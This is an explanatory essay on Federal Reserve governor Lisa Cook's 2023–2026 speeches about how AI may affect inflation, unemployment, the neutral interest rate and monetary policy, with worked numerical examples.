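# Lisa Cook on how the Federal Reserve should account for AI in monetary policy

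## Who Lisa Cook is and the economic ideas her argument uses

Lisa D. Cook is an American economist and one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States. Since 2023 she has given a series of speeches on what artificial intelligence (AI) means for inflation, jobs and interest rates. She thinks AI will probably make workers more productive, which should help hold inflation down in the long run. She also thinks nobody knows when this will happen, and that the Fed cannot set interest rates today as if the gains had already arrived.

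Cook joined the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in May 2022 and now chairs its Committee on Financial Stability. Her current term runs to January 2038. According to her official Fed biography, *Lisa D. Cook*, she was previously a professor at Michigan State University and had earlier taught at Harvard, advised the Treasury and served on President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Her research field, innovation, is closely related to AI. In a 2026 speech at Stanford, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, she said she had started her work on patents and innovation there and had researched innovation for 20 years before joining the Fed.

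Cook has one of the twelve votes on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates. The committee consists of the seven governors, the president of the New York Fed and four of the other eleven regional Fed presidents in rotation, as investingLive noted in *The US Senate has voted to give Lisa Cook a 14-year term* (2023). Her speeches on AI carry a note that the views are her own and not necessarily those of her colleagues. She said in *AI: A Fed Policymaker's View* (2025), and again at Stanford, that the FOMC does not use AI to develop or set policy.

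### How the Fed moves demand

Congress gave the Fed its present goals in 1977. The law names maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, and the first two are known as the dual mandate (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The FOMC defines stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which tracks what consumers pay. It sets no numerical goal for employment because, according to its statement of goals, maximum employment "is not directly measurable" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *How We Conduct Monetary Policy* defines maximum employment as the highest level of employment that the economy can sustain while inflation stays stable.

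The Fed's main tool is the policy rate, or federal funds rate, which banks pay to borrow from one another overnight. When it falls, other borrowing costs tend to fall too, so households buy more and firms invest more. Sellers hire workers to meet the extra demand, and wages and other costs may rise, which pushes up inflation. Raising the policy rate has the opposite effects. The Fed cautions in its public explanation that these links are neither direct nor immediate, so the committee has to set the rate for the economy it expects some months ahead.

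The Federal Reserve's policy rate mainly affects demand. Changing it cannot produce more electricians or power stations in time to relieve a shortage. At each meeting, policymakers therefore have to estimate how much demand the economy can sustain before inflation picks up, which no statistical agency can measure.

### Four quantities that nobody can observe

Potential output is the most that the economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The Congressional Budget Office, or CBO, which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, defines it as the maximum sustainable output given the economy's labor, capital and productivity. The word "sustainable" matters. Output can exceed potential for a while, with factories on overtime and employers bidding for scarce workers, but CBO describes potential as the level consistent with a stable rate of inflation and not as a technical ceiling. The output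 gap, which CBO (2015) expresses as a percentage of potential, compares the two:

output gap = (actual output − potential output) / potential output

AI makes the output gap hard to estimate, as an example with invented figures shows. If the economy produces $30.3 trillion a year and economists put its potential at $30.0 trillion, the gap is +1 percent, the economy looks overheated, and the Fed has a reason to raise rates. But if AI has lifted true potential to $30.6 trillion, the gap is really about −1 percent, and the Fed has room to cut. The Fed could just as easily make the opposite mistake by crediting AI with capacity that does not yet exist and cutting rates in an economy that is already running too hot.

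Estimates of potential output can be badly wrong. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, calculated in *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP* that CBO's estimate of potential output for nonfarm businesses in 2015 was 13.3 percent below the path expected ten years earlier. This compares a decade-old forecast with a later estimate, so it overstates the error policymakers face at any one meeting, but a gap of 1 percent is still small by comparison.

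The natural rate of unemployment is the unemployment that remains when labor supply and demand are in balance and inflation is steady. CBO's definition, reproduced in DBnomics' *Potential GDP and Natural Rate of Unemployment (Quarterly)*, is unemployment from all sources except fluctuations in overall demand. People between jobs count toward it, and so do people whose skills do not match the vacancies. (CBO has called it the "noncyclical rate" since 2021, according to notes in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database.)

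Potential output is an amount of goods and services, while the natural rate is a share of the labor force, so the two need not move together. A better tool can raise potential output without changing the natural rate, while a technology that makes many workers' skills obsolete could raise both. In May 2026 Cook found that April's unemployment rate of 4.3 percent was in line with estimates of the natural rate. She took this as a sign that labor supply and demand were roughly balanced, a conclusion that depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

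Slack is idle labor and capacity that stronger demand could put to work without raising inflation. In the labor market, it is the amount by which unemployment exceeds the natural rate. For the economy as a whole, it is the amount by which output falls short of potential, called a negative output gap. If unemployment is 5 percent and the natural rate is 4.3 percent, there is slack of 0.7 percentage points, and lower interest rates can help. But if the natural rate has risen to 5 percent, there is no slack, and lower rates will mostly push up prices.

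The neutral rate is an interest rate: the one that neither stimulates nor restrains an economy at full employment and stable inflation. In *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel* (2026), a speech to business economists, Cook called it a long-run concept, the equilibrium level of interest rates that is noninflationary and consistent with maximum employment. Economists write it r* ("r-star") once they have adjusted it for inflation, and they use it to judge how tight policy is:

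policy stance = (policy rate − inflation) − r*

The Fed is holding demand back when the inflation-adjusted policy rate is above r*, and spurring it when the rate is below. If the policy rate is 4 percent and inflation is 3 percent, the inflation-adjusted rate is 1 percent. Policy is then mildly restrictive if r* is 0.5 percent, but stimulative if r* is 1.5 percent. (Strictly, the inflation to subtract is what borrowers and lenders expect, which also has to be estimated.) Because these estimates can differ, two officials can agree on every published figure and still disagree about whether rates are too high. An official needs a view on both the output gap, which describes the condition of the economy, and the stance, which describes what the Fed is doing to it.

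### General-purpose technology and the economics of ideas

How far AI could shift these quantities depends on how important a technology it is, and Cook took up that question first. In September 2023 she spoke at a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference in Toronto. Axios, in *Top Fed official sees "cautious optimism" in economic impact of AI*, called it the first time a top Fed official had discussed AI's macroeconomic implications in detail. In the speech, *Generative AI, Productivity, the Labor Market, and Choice Behavior* (2023), Cook said the consequences for monetary policy would depend on whether AI was "just another app or something more profound".

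Cook's idea of something more profound was a general-purpose technology, a term economists use for inventions on the scale of electric power or the computer. She said such a technology is widely used across the economy, improves steadily over a long period, and makes research and development more productive. She thought generative AI was likely to be widely used, since nearly every human activity involves communication, though she called the evidence of productivity gains "still patchy". In 2023 it was an open question whether the rapid technical progress could last. By July 2025 she was reporting that top scores on one index of benchmark tests had almost doubled in a year. She also thought AI could help research well beyond literature reviews, by finding patterns from which scientists might draw new hypotheses. She concluded that generative AI "seems promising" as a general-purpose technology.

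Such technologies have been slow to raise productivity. Cook's example was the electric dynamo, which American industry first used in the 1890s but which did not raise manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Firms get the full benefit only after they make what economists call complementary investments: retraining workers, changing how they manage, and replacing unsuitable equipment. Cook saw reasons to expect a shorter wait with AI, because the lag between invention and adoption has shrunk since the 19th century and computers are already widespread, but she declined to say how fast the change would come.

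The third mark, more productive research, carries most of her long-run optimism. It rests on the growth theory of Paul Romer, of whom she calls herself a student. Romer argued in "Endogenous Technological Change" (1990) that lasting growth comes from ideas, and that ideas differ from other inputs because using one does not use it up. Two people cannot drive the same truck to different places, but any number of factories can follow the same chemical recipe. In his model, the new ideas that an economy produces each year depend on the skilled labor devoted to research and on the ideas it already has:

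new ideas per year = δ × H × A

Here A is the existing stock of ideas, H is the skilled labor in research, and δ is how productive that labor is. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of the stock, δ × H. A tool that raises δ therefore raises the growth rate year after year, while one that only helps office workers write faster raises the level of output once.

Cook drew the same distinction in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for America's Workers?* (2024), a talk at Ohio State University. She cited a study in which customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour, but she found AI's potential to generate new ideas "even more promising", since each discovery further raises labor productivity, or output per hour worked. In February 2026 she added that AI gives non-experts analytical tools, so more of them can become inventors, which amounts to a larger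 H as well as a higher δ.

The weak point in this reasoning is that growth in the model stays permanently higher only if ideas do not become harder to find as they accumulate. If they do, part of AI's power may go toward just keeping discovery at its old pace. Even if Romer's account is entirely right, it describes growth over decades and gives no date at which AI's contribution should begin, so a policymaker could not use it to decide whether to raise or lower rates next month.

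### From a hope to a two-sided forecast, 2024 to 2026

Cook's next major statement on AI and productivity was *Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and the Path Ahead for Productivity* (2024), delivered in Atlanta that October. By then she considered AI "likely to become" a general-purpose technology, and she connected it to inflation through unit labor costs, which are the wages firms pay for each unit they produce. These costs grow at roughly the rate of wage growth minus the rate of productivity growth. Cook put average productivity growth since the early 2000s at about 1.5 percent a year and the latest annual figure at 2.7 percent. If wages rise by 4 percent, unit labor costs rise by 2.5 percent in the first case and 1.3 percent in the second, so faster productivity growth gives firms less reason to raise prices when workers get the same raise.

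She expressed this as a hope that productivity would serve as "a counterweight to inflation", and said the gains would come with "long and variable lags", a phrase central bankers normally use for the delay between a change in interest rates and its effects. She expected lags because firms have to adapt the technology to their own needs. Even GitHub, a software company, had false starts and spent heavily in building its AI coding tool. AI use was also poorly measured. A Census Bureau survey found 5.5 percent of firms using AI within a two-week period in August 2024, while the consultancy McKinsey, with a looser question and a less representative sample, estimated 72 percent. Cook also recalled that Alan Greenspan, Fed chairman in the 1990s, spotted the productivity gains from information technology long before they showed up in the data.

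In the Atlanta speech, Cook mentioned soaring spending on data centers and imports of semiconductors, but only as a sign that wider use of AI was coming. Nine months later, in a July 2025 speech to the NBER, she described AI as "the next general-purpose technology" and repeated that higher productivity could offset rising labor costs and reduce inflationary pressure. But she added that AI could "boost prices in the interim", because adopting it might require a surge of investment across the economy. She gave no size or date for this possible increase. She also said that AI could alter the Fed's estimate of the natural rate of unemployment.

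In February 2026 Cook said AI could change both what a rise in unemployment indicates about slack and the neutral rate itself. In May she presented evidence that demand from the AI buildout (investment in data centers, chips and power) was raising prices. By late September she was speaking more firmly about inflation, saying in Oakland that AI "appears to be adding inflationary pressures" (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). She still expected productivity gains to bring modest disinflation, a fall in the rate of inflation, within a few years, but too late to offset the pressure building in 2026. Three days later, at the New York Fed, she named the buildout as one of her main concerns for 2027 and said she worried about when the productivity gains would come and where the next supply bottlenecks would be (Saphir, 2026, *Fed's Cook sees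 AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*).

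## How AI could raise inflation before it lowers it

Cook expects AI to push inflation in both directions. Higher productivity makes goods and services cheaper to supply, while the AI buildout adds to demand for chips, builders and power. The demand comes first because firms pay for data centers long before their customers learn to work more efficiently with AI.

### How productivity gains hold prices down

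On the supply side, productivity affects inflation through the growth of unit labor costs:

unit labor cost growth ≈ wage growth − productivity growth

If wages rise by 3.5 percent a year, for example, and productivity growth picks up from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, growth in unit labor costs slows from about 2 percent to about 1 percent. Firms can then raise prices more slowly without earning less on each sale, and competition encourages them to. Faster productivity growth also raises potential output because the same hours of work produce more, so spending can grow faster before it causes shortages.

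Productivity gains from AI may not lower inflation. Firms with few competitors may keep the savings as profit. Workers may also win larger raises. If wage growth in the example climbs to 4.5 percent, unit labor costs again rise by 2 percent, so workers are better off but inflation is no lower. Finally, higher potential output lowers inflation only if demand grows less than potential output does, and households and firms that expect AI to make them richer may spend more before the gains arrive.

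Official figures for 2025 show how much the effect of productivity growth on labor costs depends on pay. In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent and unit labor costs fell by 1.9 percent (Treasury & Risk, *US productivity accelerates to fastest pace in two years*, 2026). In the fourth quarter, hourly pay and benefits rose at a 6.3 percent rate, productivity grew by 1.8 percent, and unit labor costs rose by 4.4 percent (Used Car News, *Productivity Increased in Q4*). Over the four quarters to the end of 2025, productivity grew by 2.5 percent, the same as the faster rate in the example. Unit labor costs still rose by 2.4 percent, which implies that pay rose by about 5 percent. Productivity growth kept unit labor costs from rising much faster, but it did not bring their growth below 2 percent.

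### How the buildout pushes prices up

In February 2026 Cook observed that firms were investing heavily in data centers and chips "in anticipation of future productivity gains", even though interest rates were high by the standards of the past 20 years. (She thought this investment might also have raised the neutral rate.) An AI company has to order chips, hire builders and secure power before a new data center can produce anything. Chip factories and power stations take years to expand, so at first more buyers compete for roughly the same supply, and prices rise.

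At Stanford in May, Cook said companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion in data-center plans and had carried out only a small part of them. She also said prices had risen significantly for chips, other high-tech equipment and software, wages in specialized construction trades had "picked up notably", and electricity and water prices had each risen about 5 percent over the past year. In *Economic outlook* (2026), a July speech in Washington, she added that prices of core goods, which exclude food and energy, had been rising at a 5 percent annual pace so far that year, whereas they had been falling before the pandemic. The same month, the Associated Press reported in *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (2026) that consumers were paying more for laptops and electricity.

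Cook returned to the subject on September 28 at Oakland Tech Week, in *Speech by Governor Cook on an update on AI and the economy* (2026). She said companies had committed $2 trillion to capital spending and, as in May, had spent only a small part of it. The May figure covered only data-center plans, so the two may not be comparable. She also described a less direct way AI could raise inflation: enthusiasm for AI had lifted the stock market, and households with larger portfolios were spending more.

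Her figures show that prices rose in markets where AI companies buy, but not how much of the rise AI caused. Electricity and water prices rose only about one percentage point more than consumer prices as a whole, which rose an estimated 3.8 percent in the year to April, and utilities also have to pay for fuel and repairs. Core goods include cars, clothes and furniture as well as computers, and tariffs had made many of them more expensive. Cook thought in July that the tariff increases were mostly over, but she did not say how much of the 5 percent came from AI. Her case is strongest for chips and the electronics that contain them, which are most directly linked to data-center demand.

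The effect on total demand also depends on the rest of the economy. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), weaker housing investment was, for the time being, offsetting the upward pressure on interest rates from data centers. In *Outlook for the US and Alaskan economies* (2026), an August speech in Anchorage, Cook reported that business investment had grown at a 10 percent annual rate in the first half of the year, while the level of residential investment had fallen about 3 percent. A housing slump can ease the labor shortage as electricians move from homebuilding to data centers, but it doesn't increase the supply of advanced chips.

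### How much spending is still to come

Announced plans are a poor guide to future demand because companies cancel some projects and take years to complete others. For her $1.5 trillion figure, Cook cited work by Fed staff that accounts for this. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) forecasts national investment from records of individual projects, using the share of projects that developers abandon, the time from plan to start, and the time from start to completion. The method's estimates matched the recent history of total data-center investment.

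Suppose, as a simplified example, that developers announce $100 billion of projects, abandon 30 percent of them, wait a year to break ground, and then build at a steady pace for two years. The projects add nothing to investment in the first year and $35 billion in each of the next two. When many announced projects are still unbuilt, demand will therefore probably persist, but it will total less than the announced amount.

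The forecast for 2027 depends partly on plans that companies have not yet made. Brandsaas and colleagues assumed that new plans would arrive at between one-fourth and twice the average pace of 2024 and 2025, and forecast investment of $360 billion to $930 billion. If investment rises in proportion to new plans, that range implies about $280 billion from earlier plans alone, plus roughly $325 billion if new plans arrive at the average pace. About half of the spending in that case would come from decisions that companies could still change.

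More recent counts point toward the upper end. Construction Dive (2026), using data from the tracking firm Cleanview, reported that the number of planned US data-center projects rose by 203 percent between March 16 and August 24. But the number of operating projects rose by 124 percent over the same period, which is hard to explain by five months of construction. Part of both increases may come from the tracker finding sites it had previously missed. Project counts also don't measure how much the projects cost.

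These sources support Cook's view that the buildout will continue, but they forecast investment, not inflation. If suppliers have had time to expand, $600 billion of spending in 2027 could raise prices less than a smaller sum did in 2026. Inflation depends on whether demand grows faster than the capacity to meet it, which is why Cook worries about where the next bottlenecks will be.

### Dearer chips or broader inflation

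Cook does not think the Fed should respond to every price increase that AI causes. In her September 28 speech, she distinguished price increases within AI-related sectors from costs that spread to the rest of the economy. She argued that part of the surge in prices for chips, computers and software came from a shift in spending toward AI and should ease as supply catches up. Irwin quoted her as saying that using interest rates against it "could be a mistake" because the Fed's tools are "too blunt to target narrow sectors". She was more concerned about data centers competing with other businesses for construction, labor and energy.

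Suppose electronics make up 2 percent of consumer spending and their prices jump by 20 percent. That would add 0.4 percentage points to inflation for a year, and nothing the year after if prices stayed at the new level. To cancel the 0.4 points, the Fed would have to slow price increases across the other 98 percent of spending, which would eliminate jobs at firms that have nothing to do with AI. By the time higher interest rates had their full effect, the jump in electronics prices might already have dropped out of the inflation figures.

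Broader inflation does not fade so easily. When companies building data centers bid up electricians' pay, hospitals and homebuilders have to match it. Higher electricity prices raise costs for supermarkets and factories, which may then raise their own prices, and workers facing higher bills may ask for more pay. Higher interest rates can interrupt this by reducing demand across the economy, including spending that comes from stock-market gains. They have less effect on the buildout itself if AI companies keep investing regardless of borrowing costs. In that case, most of the drop in spending would come from housing and other sectors that depend more on credit.

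The two kinds of pressure are harder to separate in published data because a single price index combines them. "Trimmed mean" inflation, which leaves out the most extreme price changes each month, can help show how widespread the increases are. If core inflation rises while the trimmed mean stays flat, a few categories are probably responsible. If both rise, the pressure is broader. Neither pattern would show that AI is the cause, because tariffs and oil also affect some prices more than others.

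Comparing places with and without data centers gives better evidence of what the data centers cause. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports that data-center construction does not affect wages but raises home prices by 2 to 5 percent. The wage result is evidence against the idea that local labor costs are spreading the price pressure, though the home-price result suggests a spillover through housing. Unchanged overall wages are consistent with what Cook said about specialized construction trades, because those trades are a small part of the workforce and a measure of overall wages could easily miss them. A local comparison could also understate a national effect, because if electricians travel to wherever the work is, their pay rises everywhere and the difference between places shrinks.

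Wages and inflation expectations are a third check, and in the summer of 2026 they were reassuring. In July Cook said that most measures of wage growth were still slowing and appeared consistent with 2 percent inflation, and that medium- and long-run inflation expectations were mostly stable. If AI costs had been feeding into pay across the economy, wage growth should have been picking up. The evidence through September is therefore consistent with AI putting strong pressure on prices in electronics and some in energy and construction, with little sign that it was pushing up wages generally. The case for a rate increase also rested on inflation having been above target for more than five years, and on Cook's fear that firms and workers were getting used to it.

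A temporary shortage should end as suppliers expand, and in August Cook expected some of the pressure from the buildout to ease in this way. By October 1 she was less confident, saying it might "not resolve very quickly", as Saphir reported. A temporary shortage and the start of lasting inflation can look the same to policymakers for many months.

### When the productivity gains might arrive

In September, Cook forecast "modest disinflation within the next few years", too late to lower inflation in 2026. Price pressure from AI persisted into November, when Chicago Fed President Austan Goolsbee said data-center construction and AI investment were contributing to high inflation, according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026).

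Her other statements about timing are harder to reconcile. At a February panel discussion, she said AI's impact might take five to ten years to appear in economy-wide productivity statistics, as Curran reported in *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026). That would mean 2031 at the earliest. Yet in July she called labor productivity "booming", with growth of about 2.5 percent a year over the previous two years.

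These two statements are compatible if most of the boom has other causes. Cook did not attribute it to AI in July, and in May she said many businesses had not yet used AI to reorganize work. The vast majority of small firms in a Fed survey said AI had not changed their labor costs. But Cook seems to think AI has already contributed something, since in February she discussed what would follow "if AI continues to raise productivity". Her position makes most sense if AI's contribution so far is too small to pick out in national data.

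The five to ten years are harder to reconcile with disinflation in "the next few years". AI could lower costs before economists can measure its effect, and a small effect would fit her word "modest". She may also have become more optimistic between February and September, as AI systems improved. Either way, she has not said how large a gain she expects or what evidence would bring the date forward, so her forecast is hard to test and it is unclear how the Fed would recognize the gains.

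A small gain from AI would be hard to spot in the productivity statistics. In 2025 quarterly productivity growth swung from about 5 percent to 1.8 percent, far more than AI could plausibly have contributed in so short a time. Revisions add to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, partly because it found that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it first thought. Officials would need several years of data to be confident that AI had added half a point to growth.

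The official figures for 2025 are close to the pace Cook described in July. Productivity grew 2.5 percent over the four quarters, though its average for the year was only 2.1 percent above 2024's, according to Used Car News. In May Cook had said productivity growth was above its pre-pandemic average. None of these figures separates AI's contribution from that of other causes, so they give the Fed little reason to expect disinflation from AI sooner than Cook does.

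## Why AI could change the meaning of unemployment and the neutral interest rate

In her speech to business economists on February 24, 2026, Cook raised two issues beyond AI's direct effect on prices. AI might raise unemployment in a way that lower interest rates cannot fix, and it might change the neutral rate, which the Fed uses to judge how tight its policy is. She was studying both possibilities and said it was too early to know exactly what form they might take.

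### When unemployment rises without slack

The Fed usually treats a rise in unemployment as a sign of slack, meaning that spending is too weak to employ everyone who wants work, and cuts rates in response. Cook said that in a productivity boom "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack". The Fed might then be unable to reduce unemployment by cutting rates without adding to inflation, and would have to choose between higher unemployment and higher inflation.

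Cook left most of the steps in this argument implicit. It depends on three conditions. First, AI eliminates jobs before new ones appear, which Cook had called a risk in Miami earlier that month. Second, output stays strong in the meantime because firms using AI can produce as much as before with fewer people. Third, the people who lose their jobs can't fill the existing vacancies, at least for a while. A programmer, for example, can't become a nurse or an electrician in a few months. If all three conditions hold, the natural rate of unemployment rises. A rate cut would then increase demand for kinds of workers who are already scarce, and would raise pay and prices more than employment.

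An example with invented figures shows what is at stake. Unemployment rises from 4.3 to 5.3 percent, or by about 1.7 million people in a labor force of 170 million. People expect inflation of 2 percent, and each percentage point of slack lowers inflation by 0.3 points, a relationship that economists call a Phillips curve:

inflation = expected inflation − 0.3 × (unemployment rate − natural rate)

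The Fed then cuts rates by enough to bring unemployment back to 4.3 percent.

| | Natural rate stays at 4.3% | Natural rate rises to 5.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Slack before the cut | 1 point | None |
| Inflation before the cut | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Inflation after the cut | 2.0% | 2.3% |

If the natural rate hasn't changed, the cut puts 1.7 million people back to work and returns inflation to target, but if the natural rate has risen, the same cut pushes inflation above target. Once people expect 2.3 percent inflation, keeping unemployment at 4.3 percent produces inflation of 2.6 percent the next year and 2.9 percent the year after. The published unemployment rate is the same in both cases, so the Fed cannot use it to tell which one it faces. The natural rate could also have risen by a smaller amount. If it rose to 4.8 percent, half of the extra unemployment would be slack and a smaller cut would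 be right.

### Where the argument could fail

The argument is weakest where it infers from strong output that the economy has no slack. AI raises how much the economy can produce, so output can grow quickly and still fall short of potential. Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent in a year, the labor force stays the same size, and spending grows by 2 percent after inflation. Growth of 2 percent looks healthy, but firms can meet that demand with about 1 percent fewer workers, and unemployment rises from 4.3 to about 5.3 percent. If the people laid off could do the jobs that more spending would create, this is ordinary slack and a rate cut would help them.

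The American economy was close to this in 2025. Cook said in her July 2026 speech that output grew by 2.0 percent that year and that labor productivity had grown by about 2.5 percent a year over the previous two years. The two figures cover different periods, so the comparison is rough. Unemployment rose little because the supply of workers was also weak. In Miami, Cook linked slow job growth to immigration policies and demographics, and said labor demand had eased roughly in line with supply. If the labor force had grown faster, more people might have been unemployed, although a larger population would also have spent more.

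Displaced workers may also compete for more jobs than the argument implies. An accountant whose job disappears can apply for work in sales, office management or teaching, though not surgery. Employers with more applicants can offer smaller raises, so wage growth slows in many fields besides accounting. These job seekers hold inflation down, so they are part of the slack.

Much therefore depends on how long people take to find other work. According to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026), economists told Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh in November that white-collar workers might experience a "China shock". The term refers to the American factory jobs lost when Chinese imports surged in the 2000s. Many manufacturing towns took years to recover. A similar shock to white-collar work could keep the natural rate high for a long time, as Cook's argument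 requires. But the same economists described the use of AI as "wide but shallow", which suggests displacement on such a scale was still some way off.

It is also possible that AI will not reduce employment. Mary Daly, who heads the San Francisco Fed, recalled in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly on AI and the Economy* that the productivity boom of the 1990s came with a very strong labor market. She repeated an explanation she had heard at a roundtable: when AI makes an employee much more productive, the firm wants more such employees. Whether the firm needs more workers depends on how much its sales grow. If output per worker rises by 25 percent and sales rise by 30 percent, it needs 4 percent more workers. If sales rise by only 10 percent, it needs 12 percent fewer. The 1990s are evidence that a whole economy can have faster productivity growth without higher unemployment, but AI may take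 over more of a worker's tasks than the computers of that decade did.

AI could also raise unemployment if it disappoints investors. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reported Warsh's warning that returns on AI investment could fall short and share prices drop, "leading to an economic slowdown and a more notable rise in unemployment". People would then lose their jobs because spending had fallen, and the usual remedy of lower interest rates would be appropriate. Cook's conclusion therefore applies to workers whom AI replaces during a boom, not to every job loss related to AI.

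Even where workers do lack the right skills, leaving unemployment high does harm that her argument omits. People who are out of work for a long time lose skills and contacts, so slack that the Fed ignores can raise the natural rate of unemployment. Employers who are short of staff sometimes train applicants they would otherwise reject. An interest rate cut could therefore lower the natural rate a little, though probably too slowly to prevent some inflation first.

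### What the labor market has shown so far

In February Cook thought the transition had begun but was too small to see in national totals. AI had advanced quickly in coding, and demand for coders had declined. Unemployment among recent college graduates had risen over several years, and some employers were using AI for tasks that entry-level staff used to do. But overall unemployment was 4.3 percent and there were few layoffs. Christopher Waller, another Fed governor, said the same day that talk of AI replacing people was overstated, Curran reported.

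The evidence on graduates is hard to interpret because people looking for a first job suffer whenever firms hire slowly, whatever the reason. In July Cook described a "low-hire, low-fire environment" and suggested several possible causes: long-term structural shifts, excessive hiring after the pandemic, and more working from home. She added in August that hiring might have slowed in some sectors vulnerable to AI.

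Some of the figures she gave in Miami looked more like ordinary slack. Youth and Black unemployment had risen since the previous spring, and both tend to respond more strongly to the business cycle than overall unemployment does. The share of workers working part time for economic reasons had jumped at the end of 2025. Weak demand would explain this better than AI would, since AI's clearest effects were on coders and perhaps graduates. Cook still judged the labor market to be roughly in balance, and later data supported her. Employers added more than 100,000 jobs a month on average from April through June, job openings rose, and unemployment was 4.2 percent in June.

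In July and August, Cook said that the most dire predictions about AI and jobs had not come true. She still considered job loss from AI a significant risk, though no greater than a year earlier. By late September she saw limited evidence of widespread disruption, according to Irwin. Her claim about slack remained untested through the summer of 2026 because the rise in unemployment it concerns had not happened.

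If unemployment rises, Cook's preferred indicators may not show why. In the question session at Stanford in May, transcribed in *From Digital Assets to AI* (2026), she said she typically watches the unemployment rate, the share of people in the labor force, and new claims for unemployment insurance. All three would worsen in a recession, but they could also worsen if AI replaced large numbers of workers. Insurance claims would also miss most graduates who have never had a job, because unemployment insurance generally covers people who have lost one.

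Data on vacancies and wages would help identify the cause. When displaced workers lack the skills for the open jobs, vacancies stay high as unemployment rises, and pay for those jobs climbs. When spending is too weak, vacancies fall and wage growth slows. Wage growth was already slowing in July, so a rise in unemployment then would most naturally have indicated slack. The distinction matters for Cook's votes. At Stanford, Cook said she would be prepared to lower rates "should the labor market deteriorate", but did not say whether she would do so if AI were the cause. Her February argument implies that she might not.

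### Why Cook looks to other policymakers

The Fed sets one policy rate for the whole economy, so it cannot direct the jobs that a rate cut creates to former programmers. Cook said monetary policy had a role, but that education and workforce policy might be better suited to helping displaced workers "in a more targeted way". In August she took a similar view of households' wider worries, including jobs, AI, and the cost of housing and childcare. She said the remedies lay largely outside monetary policy, and that the Fed could help most by returning inflation to target.

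This division of labor makes sense when skills are the problem, because retraining can lower the natural rate. In the earlier example, training that lowered the natural rate from 5.3 percent back to 4.3 percent would let unemployment fall by one point with inflation at 2 percent. But training does not create demand, so in an economy with too little spending, newly qualified electricians would compete for the same few vacancies and would need lower interest rates as well.

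Cook did not say which programs she had in mind, how large they should be or who should pay. Training people for jobs that do not exist yet is also hard. She noted that 60 percent of today's occupations did not exist in 1940, and that we cannot yet imagine many of the occupations AI will bring. That record is a good reason to expect new work eventually, but it covers more than 80 years, so it offers little reassurance to someone who loses a job next year.

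### Why the neutral rate may be higher now

Cook's other claim was about the neutral rate, which depends on how much people want to save and how much firms want to invest. When firms want to invest more, the neutral rate rises, because total spending would exceed what the economy can produce unless a higher interest rate led some households and firms to postpone spending.

Around the 2008 financial crisis and in the decade after it, economists expected the opposite problem, that savings would pile up for lack of good investments and growth would stay low, as Warsh recalled in *In Our Time* (2026), a speech at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The AI buildout gives investors a use for those savings. Because this investment was soaring despite high interest rates, Cook thought the neutral rate might be higher than before the pandemic. In the panel discussion that followed, she said the Fed's forecasts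 already accounted for AI's possible effects on the neutral rate, according to Curran.

A higher neutral rate (r*) loosens policy even if the Fed leaves its policy rate unchanged. If the policy rate is 4 percent, inflation is 2.5 percent and r* is 0.5 percent, the inflation-adjusted policy rate is 1.5 percent, 1 point above neutral. If AI investment then lifts r* to 1.25 percent, the same policy rate is only 0.25 points above neutral, and the Fed would have to raise it to 4.75 percent to restrain the economy as much as before. When r* later returns to 0.5 percent, a policy rate of 4.75 percent would be 1.75 points above neutral, and the Fed would have to cut it to avoid restraining the economy more than intended.

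The investment boom is only partial evidence of a rise in the neutral rate. It shows that high rates had not deterred AI companies, but it is little evidence of how they affected homebuyers and small firms. Growth in the whole economy is a broader test. In mid-2025 the typical FOMC member expected growth of 1.4 percent that year and 1.6 percent in 2026. By July 2026, growth for 2025 had turned out to be 2.0 percent and the committee's forecast for 2026 was 2.2 percent, as Cook reported. One would expect growth to keep beating forecasts if interest rates were restraining the economy less than officials had thought. Better productivity, or less damage from tariffs than forecasters had feared, could produce the same result.

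Cook calls the neutral rate a long-run concept, but the AI buildout's effect on it may be temporary. Economists often distinguish a short-run neutral rate, which moves with events such as an investment boom, from the long-run rate that holds after they pass. Cook said AI investment "compels us to understand what is happening in the short run". The short-run rate matters more for judging whether policy is tight today, and it can rise even if the long-run rate does not change.

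### Whether the neutral rate will fall again

Cook said the increase could reverse once the productivity gains "are more fully realized". The standard textbook formula seems to point the other way:

r* ≈ ρ + g / σ

Here ρ is time preference (how strongly people prefer spending now to later), g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and σ is people's willingness to shift spending over time in response to interest rates. People who expect to be richer want to spend some of their future income today, so the interest rate must be higher to make them wait. The less willing they are to shift their spending, the higher the rate has to be.

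If ρ is 0.5 percent and σ is 1, r* rises from 2 to 3 percent when growth increases from 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year. If σ is 0.5, r* rises from 3.5 to 5.5 percent. These levels are too high to be realistic, partly because the formula ignores investors' demand for safe assets, but permanently faster growth clearly means a permanently higher neutral rate.

Cook's predicted fall in r* follows more easily if AI speeds up productivity growth a lot, but only for a time. If AI raised productivity by 10 percent over ten years and then added nothing more, growth would be about 1 percentage point faster for a decade and then return to its old pace. Because g in the formula is expected growth, r* would rise when people began to expect the gains and fall as fewer gains remained. Firms would also need fewer new data centers by then, which would lower r* further.

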